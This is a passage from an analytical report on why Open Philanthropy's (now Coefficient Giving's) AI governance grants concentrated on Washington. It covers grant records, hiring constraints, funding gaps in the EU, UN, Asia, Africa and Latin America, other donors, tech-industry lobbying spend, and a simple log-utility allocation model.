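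Habryka and Muehlhauser were partly arguing about different things. Habryka's estimate covered the whole organisation, including global health, and discounted donations that would have happened anyway. Muehlhauser's denial also covered his own, much smaller team. When Muehlhauser pointed to a large fund with several donors, Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with about $10 million a year of the fund's outside money and compared this with roughly $600 million a year in grants from Good Ventures. A sum that size hardly changes the percentage for the whole organisation but could change the team's a great deal, so both men could be right.

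The dispute matters for the tables because they rely on published grants, which may leave out gifts that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice. Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy in the United States. His team regularly recommended such work to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it. The American column would omit that money. He also thought that local donors suited some policy groups abroad better, so some foreign grants may be missing for the same reason. He gave no estimate of the foreign sums, but the American sums he described were large enough to change the result.

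Leaving out mixed grants to Oxford makes the American share look too high for the years up to 2020. From 2023 to mid-2025, the missing grants to American groups and the gifts from other donors probably make it look too low. Grants since then could move the American share either way. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted in 2026 that Coefficient Giving was hiring people in Washington to work on US AI policy, which makes a rise in American grants more likely.

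## Why the funding concentrated on Washington after 2022

In 2020 Open Philanthropy did not know whether stricter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe more or less likely, so it mostly funded research and training instead of campaigns for particular laws. In 2023 it advertised for someone in Washington to direct $10 million to $30 million of advocacy funding in a year. It announced no comparable plan for London, Brussels or Beijing. Its plans explicitly gave the United States priority from then on, although the published grants do not show a matching rise in the American share.

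### When a successful policy might do harm

Stricter rules might make AI developers more careful, but they might also give an advantage to countries that have lower safety standards and are less willing to cooperate. Muehlhauser raised this possibility in his 2020 essay and could not say whether the rules would do more good than harm. He had the same doubt about speeding up AI development in general. Faster economic growth might make countries more willing to cooperate, because there would be more to share, but it would also leave less time to prepare for the dangers.

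He called this problem sign uncertainty, because achieving a policy goal could do good or harm. It is worse than ordinary doubt about whether a campaign will succeed, because a campaign that wins a harmful law leaves people worse off than before, rather than just wasting money.

His example was a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving almost nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The expected value is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

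(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units

Each unit therefore costs $25,000 on average. Now suppose the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and the chance of achieving nothing falls to 40%:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

A large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm, but each unit now costs $50,000. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the same as the chance of benefit, the expected value would be zero.

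Open Philanthropy recommends a grant only if it expects enough benefit per dollar, so a grant may no longer qualify if its cost doubles. In 2020 it was still deciding how much benefit per dollar to require of grants like these. Its hits-based approach can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but fewer that do harm. Muehlhauser had run into the problem of possible harm more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical AI safety research.

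The same figures show why research looked attractive. If a study could reliably identify the harmful policies in advance, the funder could drop them. The 20% chance of −100 would become a 20% chance of zero, and the expected value would return to 40 units. The study would be worth up to 20 units for that grant, and more if other grants depended on the same question. Real studies are rarely so conclusive. In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that several people, including himself, had spent years on this kind of research, and that it was not clear they understood the strategy much better.

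Open Philanthropy paid for some advocacy when a goal seemed safe, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. But it had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations kept changing. It also paid for scholarships, careers advice and briefings for officials, which can be useful before anyone knows which law to support.

Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm can explain why the early money went to research and training, but not why most of it went to Americans. Muehlhauser's question about regulation covered both the United States and Europe, and a mistaken law could do harm in either place.

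### What changed in 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of high-end AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that governments, especially in the United States and China, then began to prioritize AI competitiveness and access to chips. More experts were also warning publicly about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy staff helped find signatories for the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

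In April 2023 Muehlhauser published 12 tentative ideas for American AI policy, which Lizka (2023) reposted in full on the EA Forum as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. Muehlhauser recalled his earlier doubts about which goals to pursue, said that much had changed, and offered policies that he now tentatively thought would help. He presented them as his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's, and warned that nobody had examined any of them closely enough and that some could turn out to be harmful. Open Philanthropy has since added a note to his 2020 essay that some of its content may be outdated, without saying which parts.

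In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained why he had chosen the United States. He called it a good place to start and plausibly the most important jurisdiction, because the leading AI companies are there and many other countries sometimes follow American policy. He also knew much less about politics elsewhere. The companies' location would give any funder a reason to begin in Washington, but the lack of foreign expertise was specific to Muehlhauser's team, and Open Philanthropy could have hired people who knew Brussels or London.

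In another footnote, he explained why he left out new global agreements and institutions. He thought the world needed global regulation, but he had not seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States could adopt an effective policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it was doing with the chip controls. If he was right, a grant for American policy could also be an early step towards international rules.

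The chip controls are a favourable example of American policy spreading abroad, because the United States had unusual power over the industry. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and foreign makers of chipmaking equipment rely on American technology. The Netherlands and Japan, home to some of the most important equipment makers, adopted similar controls in 2023. Rules for AI developers did not spread in the same way. The EU adopted binding duties for general-purpose models in 2024, before Congress had passed any comparable law.

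Despite its caveats, the April post affected Open Philanthropy's plans. When the funder advertised for an advocacy specialist six months later, it gave the "tentative policy ideas" as examples of what the new employee might promote.

### The October 2023 job advertisement

The governance team wanted to distribute more than $100 million a year. To help it do so, Open Philanthropy advertised in October 2023 for generalists, a specialist in US policy advocacy, and an expert on technical tools for governance, such as hardware features that would let a government check how a company uses its chips.

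The advocacy specialist would work in Washington and lead Open Philanthropy's strategy there. The job could involve lobbyists and media campaigns as well as grants. The specialist would probably direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, depending on the opportunities, and could direct substantially more later if the results seemed good. Open Philanthropy said it had separated this job from the generalist one because of its "high priority". This statement is stronger evidence than Muehlhauser's post because the organisation itself published it.

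The generalists were responsible for work on other governments. They could choose specialisms from a list of nine examples, or have none. The list included the EU, the UK, China, international governance, American policy research, and subjects such as law and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy could therefore have filled every generalist post without hiring anyone to focus on the EU.

A specialist in the EU or the UK would identify useful policy changes and make sure someone worked them out in enough detail for others to promote and adopt. The advertisement did not mention lobbyists, campaigns or a budget for them. A China specialist would follow the country's AI industry and try to improve understanding between China and the West. A specialist in international governance would look for workable forms of multilateral governance and try to help the most important states coordinate. Generalists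 could live abroad but had to be available for calls during most of the American working day, which lasts until late evening in Brussels.

The advertisement shows what Open Philanthropy planned, not what it spent. If the team had distributed exactly $100 million, American advocacy would have received 10% to 30% of it. The advertisement did not break down the rest, some of which would have paid for American research and training. The funder may also have created a separate post to fill a gap, since Trevor Levin already covered the EU, among other places. Advocacy probably remained a small part of the work for some time. In November 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that most of the funder's AI money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, not to arguing for specific measures.

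### Too few people to make the grants

In an online question session in October 2023, published as *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), Muehlhauser explained why the team was short of staff. He had led AI governance grantmaking since about 2019. For a few years the strategy was unclear and priorities changed quickly, and he did not want to hire people for jobs that might soon disappear. In retrospect he called this "a mistake" and wished he had started expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 there was far more work than he could do, so he held private hiring rounds and recruited Levin, Alex Lawsen and Julian Hazell. In October 2023 they were all overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities because they lacked time.

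If Muehlhauser and these three recruits had made all the grants themselves, each would have had to direct about $25 million a year. Finding more people was difficult. Muehlhauser had run about four hiring rounds, and he thought that in each one he would have hired far fewer people or nobody without the top few candidates.

The delay came partly from uncertainty about whether particular policies would help or harm, because a team that didn't know which goals to pursue also didn't know whom to hire. It set the work back in Europe, where a specialist hired in 2021 could have followed the AI Act almost from the beginning.

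New staff also helped decide the strategy. A governance team member who had joined in June 2023 wrote on Open Philanthropy's page for the question session that the strategy was changing fast and that a new employee could shape it in unexplored areas. The choice of which jobs to fill first therefore probably affected where the money went, since someone hired to find projects in Washington would mostly find them there.

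According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), staff time was still the main limit on the funder's impact, although by then a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A small grant can take nearly as much staff time as a large one. In its call for governance proposals, Coefficient Giving said that other funders should ideally pay for projects costing less than $200,000 a year. This preference may have hurt new policy groups abroad more than large American institutes.

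### Which explanation has the best evidence

The location of the AI companies is the best-supported explanation. Muehlhauser gave it as a reason six months before the hiring round, and it applies specifically to the United States. It also fits his 2021 guess that officials in the United States, China and a few other places would make many of the most important decisions about AI. The role of chips is partly inference. He wrote that the export controls helped preserve a single supply chain to which governments could later apply safeguards, but he did not list chips among his reasons for starting with the United States.

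Location helps explain why Washington came first, but it is a weaker explanation for why Open Philanthropy planned so little for other capitals. The EU can impose duties on an American developer that sells there, and Muehlhauser thought many of his 12 ideas would plausibly be good in other countries too. Posting as lukeprog, he later suggested that the network of national AI safety institutes, the draft EU code of practice and the chip controls were among the most concrete progress on the worst risks. That view was a good reason to hire for Brussels as well.

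The second explanation is a shortage of staff time. The funder said it had too few staff, but the effect on geography is an inference, since a shortage reduces grants everywhere. It probably held back foreign work more, because Muehlhauser knew less about foreign politics and the only advocacy post was for Washington. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks) describes people, not money, as the funder's biggest constraint. If that was already true in 2023, a grant in Washington used staff time that could have gone to investigating a group in Brussels, rather than money that could have funded it.

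The evidence for donor preference is weaker. In November 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that some groups could achieve more with little or no money from Good Ventures. One example he gave was some types of policy organisation outside the United States, for which he thought local funders were more appropriate. He named no countries or organisations and gave no sums, and he was writing a year after the job advertisement. His statement can explain why Open Philanthropy left some foreign groups to other donors, but it doesn't explain why American advocacy became a priority or show that Good Ventures generally preferred American policy work. The clearest restriction he described was on right-of-centre advocacy in the United States, and that restriction would have reduced Good Ventures' American grants.

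Political exposure is the explanation with the least support, and most of the argument for it is inference. A foreign government might distrust a policy group funded by an American billionaire. That could explain the remark about local funders, though Muehlhauser did not say so. He did say that some organisations may prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' connections to particular grantees and AI companies. He had such a connection himself in 2023, as an unpaid member of Anthropic's board with no shares in the company. But a connection like that could embarrass a think tank in Washington as easily as one in Brussels, so it does not clearly explain why the funding concentrated on Washington.

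The American work attracted opposition too. A reader of Lizka's repost quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who likened one of the chip proposals to "a complete surveillance society" and predicted that it would hurt effective altruism's reputation. Berger and Oehlsen also described new, well-funded opposition to many AI safety efforts, and called it crucial to keep bipartisan support possible. Open Philanthropy still created a post for advocacy in Washington, which suggests that fear of exposure did not decide where it worked.

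### What Coefficient Giving now says about work abroad

According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 advertisement, the governance team directed more than $140 million in 2025. Published grants that can be dated with certainty to that year add up to less than a tenth of that amount, so counting published grants by country misses most of the recent money. The advertisement says the team works on both American and international policy but doesn't give the split between them. The table compares what the funder has said about each arena with its 2023 plans.

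| Arena | October 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Separate advocacy post in Washington; policy research as an optional specialism | One or more specialist posts, preferably in Washington; separate leadership since July |
| EU | Optional specialism | No dedicated post |
| UK | Optional specialism | No dedicated post |
| China | Optional specialism | Specialist post for a fluent Mandarin speaker |
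| International governance | Optional specialism | No dedicated post; "International Policy" in a team's name since July |

China is the only area of Coefficient Giving's foreign work to get its own specialist post. The funder expected the specialist to find ways for China to contribute to AI safety and work with Western countries, for example through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The post shows that Coefficient Giving still considered some cooperation worth funding, although it also wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI.

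For its American work, Coefficient Giving wanted people who understood politics as well as policy, such as experts who could build lasting support across parties and strategists who had run or funded issue campaigns. It described no similar role for Europe. Generalists could investigate grants in any country, so it could still fund European work without a dedicated post. But the team considered experience of American policy particularly valuable even for generalists.

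The reorganisation of July 2026 may give work outside the United States more room. Muehlhauser helped recruit Caleb Watney to take over American policy from him, according to Coefficient Giving's announcement of the appointment. Ed Williams, who joined the funder in May and now works on Muehlhauser's renamed team, previously worked on data centre policy in the British civil service, according to his profile, Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*. The profile does not list the countries he covers. Policy work abroad still shares a team with the rest of the governance work, including technical research, while Watney is hiring people specifically for American policy.

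Coefficient Giving's update on its expansion mentioned Watney's work in Washington but no plan for policy work in any other capital. If Watney eventually takes over all the American policy grants, as the funder hopes, Muehlhauser and his staff will have more time for other governments. Muehlhauser said in 2023 that lack of time was the reason for turning down so many projects.

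## What was left thinly funded, and who else pays

No public list shows which projects Muehlhauser's team turned down for lack of time, so outsiders have to infer the gaps from what groups received and what they say they lacked. A small grant total is weak evidence of a gap, because some work is cheap. An arena is thinly funded if decisions made there affect the risks from AI, few independent groups work on those decisions, and at least one capable group reports a lack of money. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a group that closes quietly leaves no public appeal for funds, and one that is still raising money has a reason to exaggerate its need.

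The most useful recent record of small grants comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to make. In its 2026 round, it also recommended grants for Moskovitz to make. The table sorts that round's grants to nine groups by the arena where each group mainly works. All nine grants were for general support, so some of the money may pay for other work. The last column shows sums that the fund lists separately. These probably depend on what each group raises elsewhere, because the separate sum in GovAI's 2025 entry was matching money.

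| Arena | Recipient | From Tallinn | From Moskovitz | Listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU capitals | French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) | $145,000 | – | $53,000 |
| EU capitals | PauseAI Deutschland | $38,000 | – | – |
| Standards | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $28,000 | $20,000 | – |
| AI Act enforcement | European Center for Not-for-Profit Law | $142,000 | – | – |
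| EU and international | The Future Society | $42,000 | $277,000 | $150,000 |
| United Nations | Simon Institute | $143,000 | – | $138,000 |
| China expertise | Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 | $1,246,000 | $206,000 |
| Asia | Singapore AI Safety Hub | $474,000 | – | $496,000 |
| Africa | ILINA Program | $121,000 | – | $459,000 |

### National capitals, standards and enforcement in the EU

National governments must approve changes to EU law and set up authorities to apply the AI Act in their own countries. Three of them nearly blocked the rules for general-purpose models in 2023. Yet only four groups in the grant records and appeals work on catastrophic risk from a national base: CeSIA and SaferAI in France, PauseAI Deutschland in Germany, and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on Spain as well as Latin America.

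The Observatorio is the one clear case of a shortage. Under its earlier name, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, it sought another $733,000 to cover its work in 2023. According to a later update on the EA Forum, its major fundraising had failed and only private donors were keeping it open. It had just published a report on the AI Act's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test systems under official supervision.

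By November 2024 the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had since secured money for its AI work, but its other projects were in trouble, it wrote in *Don't let other global catastrophic risks fall behind*. In *Emergency call for ORCG support* it asked for at least $55,000 within a month to keep those projects going. It also told donors that it had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice that year. Open Philanthropy's two grants to the group may explain part of the recovery in its AI funding. No public appeal shows a similar shortage in Berlin, Rome or Warsaw, which could mean that groups there have enough money or that there are too few groups there to make such appeals.

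The funding gap for standards work is better documented. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $228,000 for the AI Standards Lab and its partner, with another $100,000 listed separately. A year later the total was $48,000, which is probably too little to employ one experienced specialist for a year. The drop came just as the EU delayed the high-risk rules, when the lab could have used the extra time. The fund does not explain the drop. Its advisers may have thought less of the work, or the lab may have found other donors.

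Two other nonprofits, the consumer group ANEC and the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, are known to have funding for work on AI standards. Algorithm Audit used a grant to hire full-time staff and lead work on a Dutch technical agreement, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. In that €1.8 million round of renewals, the fund assessed proposals from 24 grantees and renewed 14, but did not say what happened to the other ten.

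The case is weaker for monitoring the AI Office. Three groups are known to be connected to this work: the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which wrote a guide to enforcement for the European AI & Society Fund. The only grant for it with a stated amount is Ada's €40,000 a year, which also covers the Digital Omnibus. CFG's 35 staff work on many subjects, so the number of people monitoring the AI Office full time is unknown.

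There is no record of a closure, cut or cancelled project in enforcement work. The closest evidence is the European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), which describes a small community with "scant resources" that had to analyse 300 pages of Omnibus proposals and could not build longer-term strategies while it did so. The briefing was an appeal to donors, mainly about groups that defend rights. Its account of the workload is credible, but it does not show that a particular study of the AI Office went unwritten.

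### The UN and European expertise on China

The Simon Institute is the only group in the grant record that works mainly on the UN and AI. Carnegie, The Future Society and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) do some related research. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) gave SIPRI 373,000 Swedish kronor, about $40,000, to study how interactions between AI agents could threaten international security. SIPRI wanted to raise the subject with diplomats and help design a possible larger project. The foundation also gave 639,830 kronor to a researcher at Uppsala University for work on measuring how well AI systems can coerce people.

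None of these groups has reported a closure or a cut in its UN work. The Simon Institute is at risk because it depends on Open Philanthropy, and the $143,000 from Tallinn in 2026 would replace only a fifth of what Open Philanthropy's grant provided each year. But the UN's new bodies cannot impose binding rules on developers, so their decisions matter less for now than those made in Brussels. A shortage of funding for UN work would be less urgent than the one in standards.

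European governments need people who understand Chinese AI policy to help them decide how to treat Chinese models and whether to support agreements that include China. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, pays to train some of these people. Its fellowship covers five years of doctoral tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year at British and North American universities, and $10,000 for research costs. The institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* lists five fellows, including one each in London, Oxford, Cambridge and southern Denmark.

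The institute took no applications for any of its fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reassessed them, and gave no date for reopening. This interrupts the supply of specialists, though the institute did not blame a lack of money. The Oxford China Policy Lab received one of the largest grants in the table, so Britain is much better served than it was. On the continent, the Danish fellow is the only person these grants are known to support, although established institutes such as MERICS in Berlin also study Chinese technology policy.

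### Governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America

Open Philanthropy has published no grants for AI policy work with an African or Asian government, apart from the dialogue with China. The Singapore AI Safety Hub has substantial support from Tallinn, and in the 2026 round it received $553,000 on behalf of another group, Neo Research. It is unclear from the entries how much of either grant pays for policy work. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but no known grant from these funders pays an independent group in Seoul to work on it.

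The ILINA Program, a Kenyan research programme on AI safety, received $369,000 in 2025 and only $121,000 directly in 2026. Its total from the fund would rise to $580,000 if it raised enough from other donors to claim all the matching money, so whether this was a cut depends on how much ILINA can raise.

The Observatorio is again the main example in Latin America. Argentina invited it to contribute to the country's 2024–2030 risk management plan, though on disasters that block sunlight, such as nuclear winter, not on AI. A small group could evidently reach a national government there, but it struggled for money in the same period. Latin America is therefore the only one of these regions with good evidence on every part of the test except the first. Most Latin American governments have little direct power over the leading developers, although their votes count at the UN.

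### The second large donor

For most of 2022, groups that Open Philanthropy had no time to investigate could try another large funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. It started in February and aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its own update. About $20 million went to AI and $2 million to relations between great powers. The update does not separate AI policy from technical research, or foreign recipients from American ones.

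The Future Fund also made grants in a way that suited small groups abroad. It gave more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours, while Open Philanthropy's investigations usually took months. Staff said they would otherwise not have known about most of these projects. An open call attracted over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69.

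Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, ending the Future Fund. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy said it would have to raise its standard for grants meant to protect the long-term future, but could not yet say by how much. It still expected to spend billions of dollars on its chosen causes over the following decades, but groups that had lost Future Fund support were likely to find its grants harder to get.

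Fewer losses are documented outside the United States than one might expect. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported for Reuters that researchers at leading universities had lost promised money, and that a Cambridge student had dropped out after a grant fell through. Others were trying to return money before anyone could order them to, so the threat of forced repayment also harmed groups that had already received their grants. The Future Fund had been a major donor to the Simon Institute, but there is no public record that the institute lost a promised payment or had to return money.

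Two later cuts may be related to FTX's collapse. The income of Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed GovAI, fell by 51% to £31.7 million in the year to June 2024, according to UKTN's *Effective altruism charity sees funding plummet after imprisonment of major donor* (2025). Bankman-Fried had been among its biggest donors. But projects were also leaving Effective Ventures and taking their donors with them, so the fall overstates the loss to the field. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects, put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. It cited uncertainty about its future income and did not name FTX as the cause. One applicant in that period emailed twice over four months and got no answer.

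None of this identifies an AI governance institute abroad that closed because of FTX. Some of the harm would go unrecorded, because a project that never started has no accounts and no staff to report the loss.

### Who else pays

The European AI & Society Fund is the main alternative funder in the EU. It pools money from other foundations and has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to groups in 27 countries. In 2024 it made €3.5 million in new grants to 45 organisations and 14 fellows, according to its report *Our impact in 2024*. In 2025 it was supporting 60 organisations, according to that year's annual report. It has also strengthened national coalitions in Germany, Italy, Spain, France, Greece and Ireland, a kind of work that catastrophic-risk donors have mostly not funded.

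The European AI & Society Fund's priorities differ from Coefficient Giving's. It focuses mostly on rights and present harms, and more than half of its grantees are social or environmental justice groups. It promised €1.89 million to 18 organisations, partly to give migrants, disabled people, sex workers and others affected by AI a voice in the debate (*Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*). A newer €2 million programme is about data centres, jobs and young people, according to a call reposted by the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. The Digital Freedom Fund also supports work in national courts, such as a Hungarian case against police use of facial recognition, which its *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants* describes without giving amounts.

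These grants help a funder worried about catastrophe only where the two agendas overlap. A rights group that defends public registers or keeps a regulator independent makes it easier for anyone to hold developers to account. But it is unlikely to have someone who can judge whether a company's test for biological risks was adequate, so more money for rights groups does little to ease the shortage of technical staff in standards and enforcement.

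New donors have joined the European AI & Society Fund. It raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The Dutch Postcode Lottery gave €1 million. Muehlhauser had suggested that local donors would suit some policy groups abroad better than Good Ventures, and the lottery fits that description. But the partners also include the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, so some of the fund's money is American.

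The funders closer to Coefficient Giving's concerns give less, or publish less about what they give:

| Funder | Known money for work outside US policy | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2.8 million in 2026 to the nine groups above, plus possible matching | Catastrophic risk |
| Future of Life Institute | Five fellowships on US-China AI governance; $129,000 for Talos | Catastrophic risk |
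| Longview Philanthropy | Support for GovAI in 2025, amount unknown | Catastrophic risk |
| Founders Pledge | None known | Several causes |
| Ford Foundation | $209,000 for US-China dialogue, 2021–2023 | US-China relations |

Longview advises large donors and had a close link to the Future Fund, which reported a $15 million grant to support Longview's grantmaking on nuclear policy and other long-term problems. Founders Pledge helps entrepreneurs give to charity. It appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list because it receives that fund's grants on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so its listing is evidence only that it handled the money. The Ford Foundation paid for Track II talks and research on critical issues between the United States and China from September 2021 to February 2023. Its description of the grant does not mention AI, and the grant ended eight months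 before the first IDAIS meeting.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added the most money in 2026. Besides its support for the nine groups, it recommended $552,000 for GovAI, $432,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $532,000 for Good Ancestors in Australia, before any matching. But the fund is less independent of Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, than it used to be. He provided 55% of the $2.8 million for the nine groups, mostly through his grant to the Oxford China Policy Lab, and nearly all of the money for Good Ancestors. A group that turns to the fund to rely less on him may still receive his money.

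A second set of advisers matters even when they are spending the same person's money. The fund recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, a campaign registered in the Netherlands that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Open Philanthropy is not known to have funded a campaign of this kind in Europe. If the fund keeps making such choices, groups that Coefficient Giving turns down will have a better chance of being considered elsewhere.

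### The industry's budget in Brussels

Technology companies spend far more on lobbying the EU than all these funders spend on watching them. Digital companies and trade associations declared €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). The 2025 total covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels*, 2025) and is about 43 times what the European AI & Society Fund awarded in new grants in 2024. Meta was the biggest spender, at €10 million (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025), which is more than CFG's entire budget.

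LobbyControl's later count, *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year in lobbying spending. It includes 23 from the technology industry, which together declared €73 million, up 58% since 2020. Amazon declared €9 million and Apple €8 million. This spending also seems to be associated with better access. When the European Commission held five workshops to prepare the Digital Omnibus, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

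These figures come from LobbyControl and its partner, Corporate Europe Observatory, which both campaign against corporate lobbying. The figures are based on what companies declare. The two groups left out 16 declarations from various industries that looked implausibly high, and they suspect that some large lobby groups report too little. The totals cover every digital law, including those on competition and privacy, so the amount spent on AI must be smaller. A charity's budget pays for research and training as well as lobbying, so the imbalance in lobbying is larger than a comparison of budgets suggests.

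No philanthropist is likely to match €151 million a year, but some of the gaps would cost very little to fill. Restoring the AI Standards Lab's direct funding to its 2025 level would take less than a tenth of the €2 million that Amazon added to its declared spending in the past year.

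## Arguments for and against the concentration

Some gaps abroad would cost little to fill, but Open Philanthropy should fill them only if the same money and staff time would not prevent more harm in Washington. People who disagree about this have different views on how much power the American government has over AI and how much extra money can achieve in a single capital.

### The case for Washington

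80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says the US government is likely to be the world's most consequential AI regulator because it has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. The page gives careers advice, but the same reasoning applies to grants. A testing requirement from Congress would bind OpenAI and Anthropic at home, whereas a European one would bind them only if they wanted to sell in Europe.

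American policy can also limit what other governments can do. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A foreign institute with excellent staff may still be unable to test a model that Washington withholds.

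80,000 Hours says that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, and illegally made fentanyl kept deaths rising through 2022. An AI law could become outdated in the same way. A funder that wants grantees to help draft a law, advise the agency that applies it and propose amendments has to support them for years, which is easier in one capital than in five.

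In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that regulating American developers from abroad no longer works. By "middle powers" he means the countries that depend on AI from the United States and China. He expects American developers to respond to burdensome European rules by asking the US administration to pressure Europe. He also thinks such rules hurt safety advocates in Washington, who have to answer the charge that they want to import European regulation.

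Leicht discusses a paper by Conjecture and ControlAI on how middle powers could force the United States to make concessions. The middle powers would have to threaten critical digital infrastructure in a country that had been their ally, and each would gain by abandoning the others. Leicht praises the paper's frank account and treats it as evidence that the strategy is hopeless. If he is right about the backlash, a grant for European regulation could do harm even if the European group did its job well.

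### The case for spreading the money

Leicht wants major funders to spend some of their money outside Washington, on work on defences in rich middle powers. He thinks criminals may use AI against these countries first, because their governments are less prepared. Such defences would help even if the US government were hostile or inattentive, for example by allowing a German hospital to withstand an AI-assisted cyberattack.

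Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposed a different kind of insurance. Middle powers could combine their control over scarce parts of the AI supply chain and use it to bargain for access to the best models. The export directive of June 2026 made the need for such a bargain clearer. But Leicht warns that countries using their position in the chip industry to halt AI development would be committing economic suicide, and even a milder threat would risk retaliation.

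The argument from diminishing returns is that groups in Washington may be unable to use much more money well. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the AI safety field there has only a handful of advocacy organisations, most of which use similar tactics. He warns that giving them large sums too visibly could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. He recommends funding a wider range of groups, but these could include more American ones, so the argument supports foreign grants only if they are among the best alternatives.

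Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) makes the case for Brussels, arguing that the code will be valuable for global governance and noting that the AI Act puts strict duties on companies such as OpenAI. Leicht partly agrees. He thinks developing a wholly separate AI product for Europe is impractical, so a rule about selling there can affect how a company builds its models everywhere.

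Finally, an international agreement requires expertise on every side. The scientists who signed the London statement in April 2026 wanted the United States and China to coordinate, but a grant that trains officials in Washington does not prepare the Chinese side. Muehlhauser's plan was for the United States to act first and then persuade others, who would still need experts to judge what it offered.

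### A simple model of the choice

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate the disagreement more exactly. It is not an estimate of what Coefficient Giving should spend.

Suppose the funder has a budget B to divide among several arenas. Arena i has an importance wᵢ, and all the importances add up to 1. The funder gives xᵢ there and other donors give yᵢ. The funder wants to make this sum as large as possible:

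Σ wᵢ · ln(xᵢ + yᵢ)

The logarithm, ln, represents diminishing returns. Doubling an arena's funding from 10 to 20 does as much good as doubling it from 50 to 100.

An extra dollar in arena i adds wᵢ ÷ (xᵢ + yᵢ). At the best split, this value must be the same in every arena the funder supports, because otherwise it could do more good by moving a dollar. Total funding in each of those arenas should therefore be proportional to its importance. If Y is the sum of everything other donors give, the funder's own share is:

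xᵢ = wᵢ(B + Y) − yᵢ

A negative answer means that other donors already give an arena more than its share, so the funder should give nothing there and divide its budget among the other arenas.

The table applies the formula to two arenas, the United States and everywhere else, with B = 100.

| US importance | Others give in the US | Others give abroad | Funder gives in the US | Funder gives abroad |
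|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 91 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 79 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 15 | 82 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 15 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 0 |

With a US importance of 0.8, the funder should spend 91 in the United States if others give 15 abroad, but only 79 if they give nothing there. The case for concentration therefore depends heavily on how much other donors give. For every dollar that others stop giving abroad, the funder should move 80 cents there. It should also give more abroad if new donors appear in Washington, doubling its foreign grants if other American funding rises from 5 to 50.

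Other donors count in this calculation only if they fund similar work. Much European giving on AI goes to rights groups, so counting all of it would make funding look less concentrated than it is.

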